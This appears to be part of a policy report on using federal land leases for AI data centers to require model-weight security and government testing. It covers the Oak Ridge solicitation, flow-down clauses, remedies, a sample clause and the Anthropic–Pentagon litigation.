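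Holbrook and colleagues report that on-site power also faces permit and pipeline delays, a shortage of workers, and air permits that can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Federal land offers little advantage here, because Portsmouth and Paducah also need large new gas plants, and building on federal land doesn't remove the need for an air permit. States differ so much that developers compare them before choosing a site. When xAI built its second Memphis data center, it put the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, where the turbines could run for up to a year without an air permit. A company willing to do that could easily turn down a federal lease it disliked.

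The clearest exception is the first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth, which can come largely from the existing grid in 2028. The department's offer is most valuable there. Developers do pay to speed up projects. The data center company QTS paid $55.1 million to bring one project forward by four months, according to a federal filing cited in Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter.

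Local opposition could make federal land more valuable, because a data center planned for a private site has no opening date if the county has rejected it. Officials are using federal land partly to get around that opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

### What bidders have done

Many companies showed interest when they didn't have to commit to anything. The Energy Department got a couple of hundred responses to its first request for information, and four of the largest technology companies came to the information day for Savannah River. Fewer companies followed through. Nobody bid for the land at Arnold Air Force Base, and the department has announced no developer in Idaho.

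Oak Ridge is better evidence that developers will accept conditions. Its solicitation included a review of foreign ties, security monitoring for the life of the lease and a power to terminate. Companies submitted proposals anyway, and the department turned them down, as Pounds reported. But the security duties were so vague that the bidders hadn't agreed to anything very burdensome.

The department also offered Oak Ridge without any money, so every project had to be viable without federal funds. This weakens the department's bargaining position because it selects companies that can raise billions of dollars on their own, which are the most able to build elsewhere, and leaves the department with no subsidy to withhold. The government offered much more at Portsmouth, where Japan provided $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement. Few private landowners could offer that. The administration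 could have asked for model security in return, but the commitments it published concern electricity bills.

### How much AI computing a lease could reach

The data centers planned at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River add up to 12.8 gigawatts. For comparison, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in June 2026 that American data centers would use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, a figure cited by the advisory firm Stout. That is an average of about 74 gigawatts.

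If all three campuses ran at full power in 2030, they would account for about 17% of the total. Adding the 3 gigawatts that officials projected for Fort Bliss would raise the share to 21%. Both figures are too high for 2030, because Portsmouth won't be complete until 2032. They also include the part of Portsmouth on private land, which a federal lease may not cover. Without Portsmouth and Fort Bliss, the share would be about 4%. But the laboratory's projection includes ordinary data centers, so the federal share of AI computing alone would be somewhat larger.

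Individual private projects are on the same scale. Meta designed its Hyperion data center in Louisiana for 5 gigawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate program has about 7 gigawatts planned, according to Quartz (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025.

Leases look a little less narrow when measured by company. OpenAI plans to take about 8 gigawatts at Portsmouth, so a well-drafted lease there could reach one of the leading developers. But OpenAI also has its Texas campus and a 1.3-gigawatt campus in New Mexico, and could do its most sensitive training at those sites instead. Holbrook and colleagues describe how Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are building or buying on-site power for other projects. None of the three is a known user of a federal site.

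### Security, speed or general rules

The Institute for Progress wants the government to offer companies faster power in exchange for better security, so that those with strong defenses don't fall behind their rivals. The institute relied on RAND's 2024 report on model weights, but that report doesn't propose a land bargain. The institute's argument fits the inequality well and shares its weakness. If a federal site doesn't provide power sooner than a gas plant in Texas would, the tenant pays for the security and still falls behind.

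The Trump administration puts speed first. President Trump's introduction to the AI Action Plan, quoted in Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. On this view, a condition that slows construction makes the country less safe, even if it helps a single site. The industry had asked for much the same policy. According to Data Center Frontier, requests from the industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, included coordinated permits, wider exemptions from environmental study and access to federal land.

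The case for speed has some merit. On the assumptions above, three months of negotiation over a security clause would cost the cloud company the equivalent of about $60 million a year, more than free land would save it. But most of that cost disappears if the developer is waiting years for power anyway, or if the agency publishes the clause with the solicitation. The case for speed also assumes that the lead stays in the country. A rival that steals the best model's weights gets much of the benefit of faster construction without building the data center that trained the model.

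A third position is that leases reach too few companies to be worthwhile, and that the government should instead use general law or agreements with developers. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large AI developers, wherever their computers are, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and secure their unreleased model weights. Congress appears not to have imposed a comparable duty. CAISI already has agreements with five major developers.

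This position is mostly right about testing, because the agreements reach more of the leading companies than any lease could, though a lease could stop a tenant from withdrawing. The case for leases is stronger for physical security, because a lease can specify the fences, staff checks and test attacks for one site, while a general law has to suit every data center in the country.

### What else a government could demand

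An agency that can use land to make a company test its models might also make it drop its own limits on how customers use them. In 2026 the Pentagon put this kind of pressure on Anthropic through its purchasing power, with no land involved. People who want to use land as leverage tend to assume that the government will ask for sensible things.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government replied that it could accept no restrictions, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In March the Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It canceled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic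 PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws.

In August a federal judge in California found that one of the two designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

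Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions were a security risk because they had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it "deemed essential", not for the company's opinions about regulating AI.

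Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, and thought Congress had hostile states in mind, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. The law also requires the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from the company. The government's lawyer answered that the government had to act quickly and feared "new red lines".

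On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

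The decision is about purchasing, so it doesn't directly govern leases. If a later court applied the same reasoning to land, though, it would strengthen the government's position. An agency could turn away a bidder that refused a testing clause, on the ground that the clause was essential, and could do the same to a bidder that refused to let the military use its models without limits.

Vague security terms make this worse. Under the Oak Ridge solicitation, the Energy Department could end a lease over a significant security risk that the tenant couldn't reduce. After Katsas's opinion, an official might argue that a developer's limits on military use are such a risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty contractors face. A drafter can avoid the problem by defining a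 security risk as theft, sabotage or foreign influence, and stating that a company's published limits on the use of its models don't count.

The government did not need leases to use this power, so leaving security and testing terms out of them would not take it away. According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June 2026 required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling or changing a model the military depends on. The same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models.

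An organization can support security terms and still oppose what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. The Institute for Progress joined a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A bidder that sees a security term in a solicitation can account for it in its bid or decline to bid, but Anthropic faced a demand to relax restrictions already in its contract.

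A tenant would be in a weaker position than Anthropic, which lost contracts but kept its models and its other customers. A developer can easily refuse a new demand before it signs a lease, but much less easily once it has put $15 billion of buildings on the government's land. If it sees a 1% chance each year of losing those buildings in a dispute like this one, its expected loss is $150 million a year, about two-thirds of what the cloud company could afford to spend on conditions in exchange for a year's head start. A department that limits its own power to add demands or end the lease would therefore offer the developer something worth more than free land, and could ask for stronger security in return.

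## Binding the company that trains the model, and enforcing the terms

A lease binds the company that signs it. At the Energy Department's sites, that company may be an investment firm, an engineering contractor or an affiliate of an energy developer. The AI model will probably belong to a customer two or three contracts away. To bind that customer, the department needs a flow-down clause, which requires the lessee to put the lease's obligations into its contracts with subtenants and customers, and a remedy for violations that the department would be willing to use.

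### From the landlord to the model

In private projects, one company may own the site and another run the data center. A power contract posted on Law Insider, a website that collects contracts, names RD Michigan as the developer, landowner and lessor for a data center near Saline, Michigan. Green Chile Ventures plans to lease and operate the building and will buy the electricity. A landlord couldn't tell from either name whose models the computers will train.

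On federal land, the chain has one more link at the top:

| Company | Its contract | What it controls | What the department loses if the duty doesn't reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessee | Ground lease from the department | Land, fences, walls and doors | Protection against break-ins |
| Cloud operator | Lease of a building from the lessee | Servers, networks and the staff who run them | Protection against hackers and disloyal staff |
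| AI developer | Service contract with the cloud operator | Model weights, copies of them and access to the model | Protection of copies, and testing |

Suppose the lease only requires the lessee to protect model weights. The lessee hires guards and rents the building to a cloud operator under a contract that doesn't mention this duty. A hacker then steals the weights through the operator's network. The department can complain to the lessee, but the lessee will reply that it never had access to that network. The department usually can't sue the operator, because a landlord generally can't enforce a lease against a subtenant that never signed it.

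A testing duty fails sooner. The lessee has no model to hand over, so it can only ask its customer's customer for a favor.

The investor term in President Biden's January 2025 order would have pushed lessees to write their own flow-down clauses. To meet the reporting and exclusion duties in the Federal Register text, a lessee would have needed contracts that let it ask customers about their investors and exclude those the government objected to. But the order left lessees to work out that they needed these terms, and a careless one might have realized it only after signing its customers.

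### The landlord's existing controls

The Oak Ridge solicitation is the most detailed public guide to what an Energy Department data center lease might contain, even though the department rejected the proposals. Sections 3.1 to 3.3 set general lease requirements, several of which could support a duty to protect or test models.

The Department of Energy requires its written approval for any transfer, assignment or sublease, and may withhold it "for any justifiable reason". Protecting a model from foreign spies should qualify. If a tenant wanted to rent a building to an AI developer, the department could refuse until the developer signed a security agreement.

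The tenant also needs the department's approval before it pledges the lease, the project's cash flow or its ownership as collateral. Lenders usually want all of these, so the department would learn of the financing before it closed. The department could then ask the lender to accept the security terms if the lender ever took over the project. The department has less freedom to refuse cross-collateralization, which means using one project to secure the debts of another, because it can't withhold that approval unreasonably.

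The ownership rule covers a transfer "in whole or in part". Read literally, that could include a sale of 1% of the project, so investors will want a threshold below which they don't need approval.

Officials and their agents can enter the property at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency, and check the doors, cameras and guard posts. But the right to enter doesn't let them read computer logs, question staff or use a model. The cloud operator may also have promised its customers that nobody else will enter their part of the building. A lease that relies on inspection has to list what inspectors may see and require the operator's contracts to allow them to see it.

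The department can end the lease under conditions "to be defined in the Lease Agreement." The solicitation names some of them, such as a serious security risk that the tenant can't reduce. A drafter who wants a missed model test to count as a breach has to add that term to the lease.

When the lease ends, the tenant must remove any buildings the department tells it to and restore the land at its own expense. The department can instead keep the buildings without paying for them. The clause does not cover data, so a drafter should require the operator to erase or destroy every drive that held model weights before a demolition crew or new tenant gets access to the building.

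The timing of removal differs between the two areas at Oak Ridge. In the larger area, the department expected removal within the 24 months after the lease ended. In the smaller one, it required removal at least 24 months before the lease ended, so a tenant would lose at least two years of operation. The department may have meant something else, and a bidder should have asked it to clarify.

The solicitation also makes "development and construction" subject to the department's security requirements. That wording covers the builders, but it doesn't clearly cover the years of operation afterward, when the model's weights would be in the building. The drafter should add "operation".

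### Whether a cloud customer is a subtenant

The department's control over subleases helps only if the AI developer is a subtenant. To decide that, courts generally ask whether the company has exclusive possession of a defined space. Many AI developers don't need any space, because they use someone else's computers over a network.

| Customer | What it gets | Is it a subtenant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer that rents a whole building | Possession of the building | Almost certainly |
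| Company that keeps its own servers in a locked area | Some space, often under a license | Depends on the contract |
| AI developer that reserves thousands of chips for years | Use of the operator's computers | Probably not |
| Ordinary cloud customer | A share of the operator's computers | No |

At Portsmouth, OpenAI plans to lease data centers from SB Energy for 20 years, so it would probably be a subtenant in any building on federal land. If the Portsmouth lease has a consent clause like Oak Ridge's, the Energy Department could ask for security and testing terms before it approves OpenAI's sublease. The department would not have that opportunity if OpenAI reserved the same computers through a cloud contract.

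A drafter can close much of this gap with the clause on permitted uses. At Oak Ridge, nobody may use the property, or be allowed to use it, except as the lease expressly permits, whether or not they are a subtenant. A lease with this wording could permit a data center in general, but permit frontier training only by companies that have signed a security and testing agreement. A tenant that let anyone else train a frontier model there would be in breach, whatever it called its contract with them.

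Bidders might object that the department had promised them more freedom. According to Sweetspot's machine-written summary of the department's answers to bidders' questions, the department planned no restrictions on future tenants unless they were foreign. It probably meant that it wouldn't exclude any type of American company in advance, since it still required approval for each sublease. But bidders could reasonably have thought they could choose their own customers.

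The department should therefore raise a flow-down clause at the start of negotiations. At Oak Ridge, it planned to give each finalist a form for a non-binding term sheet that would guide the drafting of the lease, and that form is a good place for the clause. The department had also asked bidders what they would do if a major customer left, mainly because it worried about the bidders' income. The lease could require any replacement customer to sign the same terms.

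### The draft ground lease

The title of the solicitation's Appendix I describes a draft ground lease for the smaller area, next to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but the appendix contains only a heading and a sentence about its purpose. The department appears to have posted the draft as a separate file. Sweetspot summarizes a matching ground lease for an AI data center at the laboratory.

In the summary, the tenant builds, runs and maintains the data center, follows environmental and security rules, and accepts liability for injuries and property damage. The department keeps rights of "entry and security". The draft also sets conditions for transferring or mortgaging the lease.

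The summary mentions no duty to protect model weights, test models or pass obligations on to customers. The summary is only a paragraph long and may leave one out, so anyone negotiating from the draft would need to check the full text. But the solicitation contains no such duty either, and a department that wanted to test its tenants' models would probably have told bidders.

The insurance terms also suggest that the department had an ordinary building in mind. The summary lists commercial property, general liability and builder's risk insurance, the last of which covers damage during construction. None of these would normally cover the theft of a model. A lease could also require cyber insurance, though an insurer is unlikely to cover the full value of a leading model.

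According to the summary, the department can end the lease because of a national emergency or a change in the laboratory's mission, even if the tenant has done nothing wrong. An official who disliked a tenant's AI policy might cite a change in mission to end the lease, though the tenant would probably challenge that as a pretext. Lenders will worry anyway, since they could lose their collateral through no fault of the borrower. The department could offer compensation in these cases, or give up its right to end the lease over a change in mission once the data center opens, in return for stronger security terms.

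### A sample clause

The following clause assumes that the lease defines a frontier model, as Biden's order defined frontier training. The bracketed items are for negotiation.

1. This clause covers every frontier model that anyone trains, stores or runs at the site, even in part, and every copy of its weights, wherever the copy is.
2. The tenant shall not let a company train, store or run such a model at the site until that company has signed an agreement with the department. The company must agree to protect the weights to [named standard] and to let CAISI or its successor test the model within [30] days of the end of training.
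3. The tenant shall put this clause into every contract for the use of the site or its computers, and shall require its customers to do the same in theirs.
4. A qualified assessor chosen by the department may inspect the building, security records and staff procedures twice a year. The tenant shall pay, up to [amount].
5. If anyone breaks this clause, the department shall notify the tenant and its lenders. They have [30] days to correct the breach or remove the customer responsible.

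The second paragraph is the most important because it gives the department a contract with the AI developer itself. The third prevents the companies in between from claiming they were never told. A flow-down clause without a direct agreement is weaker because the department may have to ask the lessee to sue the operator, and the operator to sue the developer.

The tenant also has to know which customers are training frontier models. A cloud operator can count the chips a customer rents without reading the customer's data. The lease could require any customer that reserves more than a set amount of computing to declare what the computing is for.

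An AI developer that accepts these terms could later move its training to another site. The clause would still cover the new model if the developer served customers with it from the federal site, because the clause applies to any model run there. It also covers models trained partly on federal land. But if a developer keeps its best model off the site entirely, it has no obligations to the department for that model. Extending the duty to every model the company trains would be harder to defend in court, so it is better to accept this gap and rely on CAISI's separate agreements with developers to fill it.

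The clause works better if someone copies the weights to another data center, because the duty applies to every copy and the developer has promised the department directly that it will protect them. Enforcing that promise is harder, because the department's inspectors have no right to enter a building in another state. The agreement should require the developer to keep a list of where each copy is and have an independent auditor check those places. It should also state how long the duty lasts after the lease ends.

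Some developers deliberately publish their weights for anyone to use. The first draft of the clause would require them to protect weights that are already public, and might treat publication itself as a breach. The drafter should exempt weights that the owner has deliberately published. If the government wants a model tested before publication, the agreement should state that requirement separately, because a power to block publication raises free speech problems.

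Inspectors who can check a site's physical security may not know how to check its servers. The sample clause calls for a qualified assessor, and the Oak Ridge entry clause already allows the government's agents to enter as well as its employees. The neighboring laboratory runs one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, so it may have staff who could help. Assessors add a security risk because each one is another person near the weights. They should be able to see how the operator protects the weights without being able to copy them.

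The assessors' reports also need protection. A detailed list of a data center's weaknesses would help an attacker, and records the department holds may be subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The assessor could keep the full report at the site and send the department only its findings. The department planned to settle its reporting requirements for Oak Ridge in the final lease, so the drafter could add this arrangement to that lease, along with a deadline for reporting a suspected theft.

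A lender will probably object that it could lose billions of dollars because a customer it has never met failed to protect a model. The fifth paragraph partly addresses this objection by letting the tenant or lender remove the customer. Thirty days may be too short for a lender, which might first have to take control of the project. A lease could give the lender more time, as long as the customer stops using the affected computers in the meantime.

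Private ground leases deal with similar concerns. In Law Insider's *Ground Lease Agreement*, a subsidiary of the data center developer Fermi rents about 5,769 acres in Carson County, Texas. The agreement's table of contents includes sections on mortgaging the lease and on "Recognition and Non-Disturbance". In such a clause, a landlord typically promises to let a lender or subtenant stay if the main tenant loses its lease.

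Such a promise gives the department something to trade. An AI developer with a 20-year sublease doesn't want to lose its data center because its landlord missed a payment. The department could promise to let the developer stay if the developer signs the security and testing agreement. The developer would have its own reason to deal directly with the department, and the lessee wouldn't have to persuade it.

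### Remedies the government would use

Ending the lease is the most severe remedy but the least credible threat, because the government would be closing a campus it had publicly celebrated, over the objections of the utility, the county and the workers. Closing the campus also wouldn't recover any stolen weights, and the developer would probably move its models to a private data center, where the lease terms wouldn't apply.

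A smaller penalty can deter a tenant more than a larger one if the tenant thinks the government is more likely to impose it. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a breach has a 50% chance of being discovered. If the tenant has $15 billion of buildings at stake but sees only a 1% chance that the government would end the lease after discovering the breach, its expected loss is $75 million. If it has a $200 million deposit and sees a 90% chance of losing it after discovery, its expected loss is $90 million. Drafters should therefore spend more time on remedies the government would actually use.

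The department already requires something like a deposit at Oak Ridge, where the tenant must provide a bond to pay for demolishing its buildings. That bond wouldn't cover a breach of security, so the lease would need a second one. A letter of credit may work better than a bond, because a bank usually pays when it receives the right documents, while a bond company may first investigate whether the tenant is at fault. Setting aside $200 million in cash would cost a tenant about $20 million a year at a 10% cost of capital, and a letter of credit would probably cost less.

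The department should also check who backs the tenant financially. Developers often create a new company for each project, and that company may own little besides the lease. The department let Oak Ridge bidders use a parent company's guarantee to prove that they had enough money. The same guarantee should cover fees and damages for security breaches.

Daily fees suit small failures, such as a late inspection. But US courts won't enforce a contract fee that is really a punishment. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a fixed charge against a company that had its dried eggs inspected late, because the delay hadn't held up delivery. A drafter should therefore base each fee on a reasonable estimate of the harm, such as the cost of extra monitoring while an inspection is overdue, and record how the department reached the figure.

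The effect of a fee also depends on who pays it. A landlord that earns $1.8 billion to $3 billion a year in rent from a 1-gigawatt campus takes in $5 million to $8 million a day, so a fee of $1 million a day would be a noticeable loss. A cloud company with revenue of $11 billion a year takes in about $30 million a day and might treat the same fee as a business expense. If the cloud company controls the failed network, its contract should require it to reimburse the landlord for the fee.

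Releasing land in stages is probably the best remedy while the campus is still growing. The department would lease enough land for the first buildings and release more only if the tenant had met its security duties. The National Nuclear Security Administration already plans a phased lease at Savannah River, though it hasn't tied the phases to model security.

Suppose a cloud company is building a 1-gigawatt campus in four equal parts and expects the whole campus to make $2.5 billion a year in profit. If the department holds back one part for six months, the company loses about $310 million in profit. The department can do this without evicting anyone or going to court.

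Releasing land in stages stops working once the tenant has all the land it wants. It is also weak where the tenant can expand onto private land next door, as SB Energy plans to do at Portsmouth. The lease has to state that later parcels are conditional, or the tenant may claim that the department promised them.

| Remedy | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a breach | Honest mistakes and small failures | A tenant may delay until the deadline |
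| Daily fee | Late inspections or reports | Large companies may simply pay |
| Deposit or letter of credit | Serious breaches after the campus is complete | Ties up money, or requires a bank |
| Withholding the next parcel | Breaches during construction | No effect after the last parcel |
| Court order | A tenant or customer that refuses to comply | Can take years |
| Ending the lease | A tenant that can't or won't control a severe risk | Too destructive to threaten often |

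The deadline for correcting a breach of the lease has to fit the breach. Thirty days is reasonable for a late report, but a company that finds an intruder in its network should have to act at once. Stolen model weights can't be recovered, so for a theft the lease should define correction as reporting the theft, removing the attacker and fixing the weakness.

The department has the most leverage before anyone signs. At Oak Ridge, it could end negotiations whenever it decided that they weren't going well. It also "temporarily paused" all its current requests for AI and energy projects on its land while it reviewed them, according to a copy of the Oak Ridge notice on BidPulsar, another contract-tracking site. That copy has a posting date of January 26, 2026. No bidder had a lease to enforce, and the pause may explain part of the long wait before the department named developers at Paducah and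 Savannah River.

### Hetch Hetchy, an earlier condition on customers

The government has enforced a condition on who could receive what federal land produced, but enforcement took decades. The Raker Act of 1913 let San Francisco build a dam in the Hetch Hetchy Valley, inside Yosemite National Park, to supply water and electricity, but barred the city from selling the electricity to a private company for resale.

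In 1925 the city began delivering power to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a private utility, which sold it to the public. The city argued that PG&E was its agent, not a buyer. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes ruled against the arrangement in 1935, and the government later sued.

In *United States v. City and County of San Francisco* (1940), the Supreme Court sided with the government and upheld an order to stop the arrangement. It based its decision on what the two parties were doing, not on what their contract called it. It also held that earlier officials' acceptance of the arrangement couldn't override the law.

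The city was still slow to comply, and its voters repeatedly refused to pay for a public system to replace PG&E's. In 1945 Ickes accepted new contracts under which PG&E carried the city's power for a fee and the city sold surplus power to public irrigation districts. PG&E kept its own customers in San Francisco.

The case supports a broad flow-down clause. A cloud operator could argue that it sells a service and has no subtenants, much as San Francisco argued that it had an agent and no buyer. A clause that covers anyone who uses the computers "under any arrangement" would make that argument harder to win.

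The case also shows why a lease shouldn't depend on lawsuits alone. San Francisco delivered power to PG&E for 15 years before the Supreme Court ruled, but a thief can copy a model's weights in hours or days. Even with a clear violation, the government only asked the courts to stop the sales and didn't try to take back the dam. It also had a stronger legal position than a landlord would, because the condition was in an Act of Congress, the Raker Act, which officials couldn't waive. They may well be able to waive a clause in a lease.

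### What a new administration could change

According to Sweetspot's summary, the department planned a 20- to 30-year lease at Oak Ridge, with options to renew. A 30-year lease signed in late 2026 would span seven presidential inaugurations, so some of the officials who enforce it will probably disagree with those who wrote it.

Federal contracts, including leases, bind later administrations, and the government may have to pay if it breaks them. Two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina when Congress passed a law that delayed their plans. In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and had to return the money. A developer with billions of dollars of buildings on federal land could claim much more.

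A new administration could still change a lot without breaking the lease. Where the lease allows, it could refuse consent to a new sublease, require changes to the security plan, or withhold a later parcel. It could also offer the tenant more land or a longer term, for example, in return for a new testing duty. When the lease came up for renewal, it could ask for new terms.

Congress could also pass a law requiring all large AI developers to test their models. It would cover tenants whose leases never mentioned testing, and the government usually doesn't owe damages under its contracts for general laws of that kind. A law aimed mainly at the government's own tenants would be easier to challenge.

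An administration that dislikes the terms can weaken them more easily. It can stop sending inspectors, approve every sublease or agree with the tenant to delete the clause. The public might not find out, and outsiders would have trouble stopping it because usually only the parties to a government contract can enforce it.

The lease can make it harder to weaken these duties without public notice. It could require the department to publish any waiver of a security or testing duty, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It could also require CAISI's written consent before the department waives a test. A president who controls both agencies could still order them to agree, but both would have to sign, and Congress would have a public record to ask about. The tenant and the department could also agree to delete these protections, so the lease should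 require them to publish that amendment before it takes effect.
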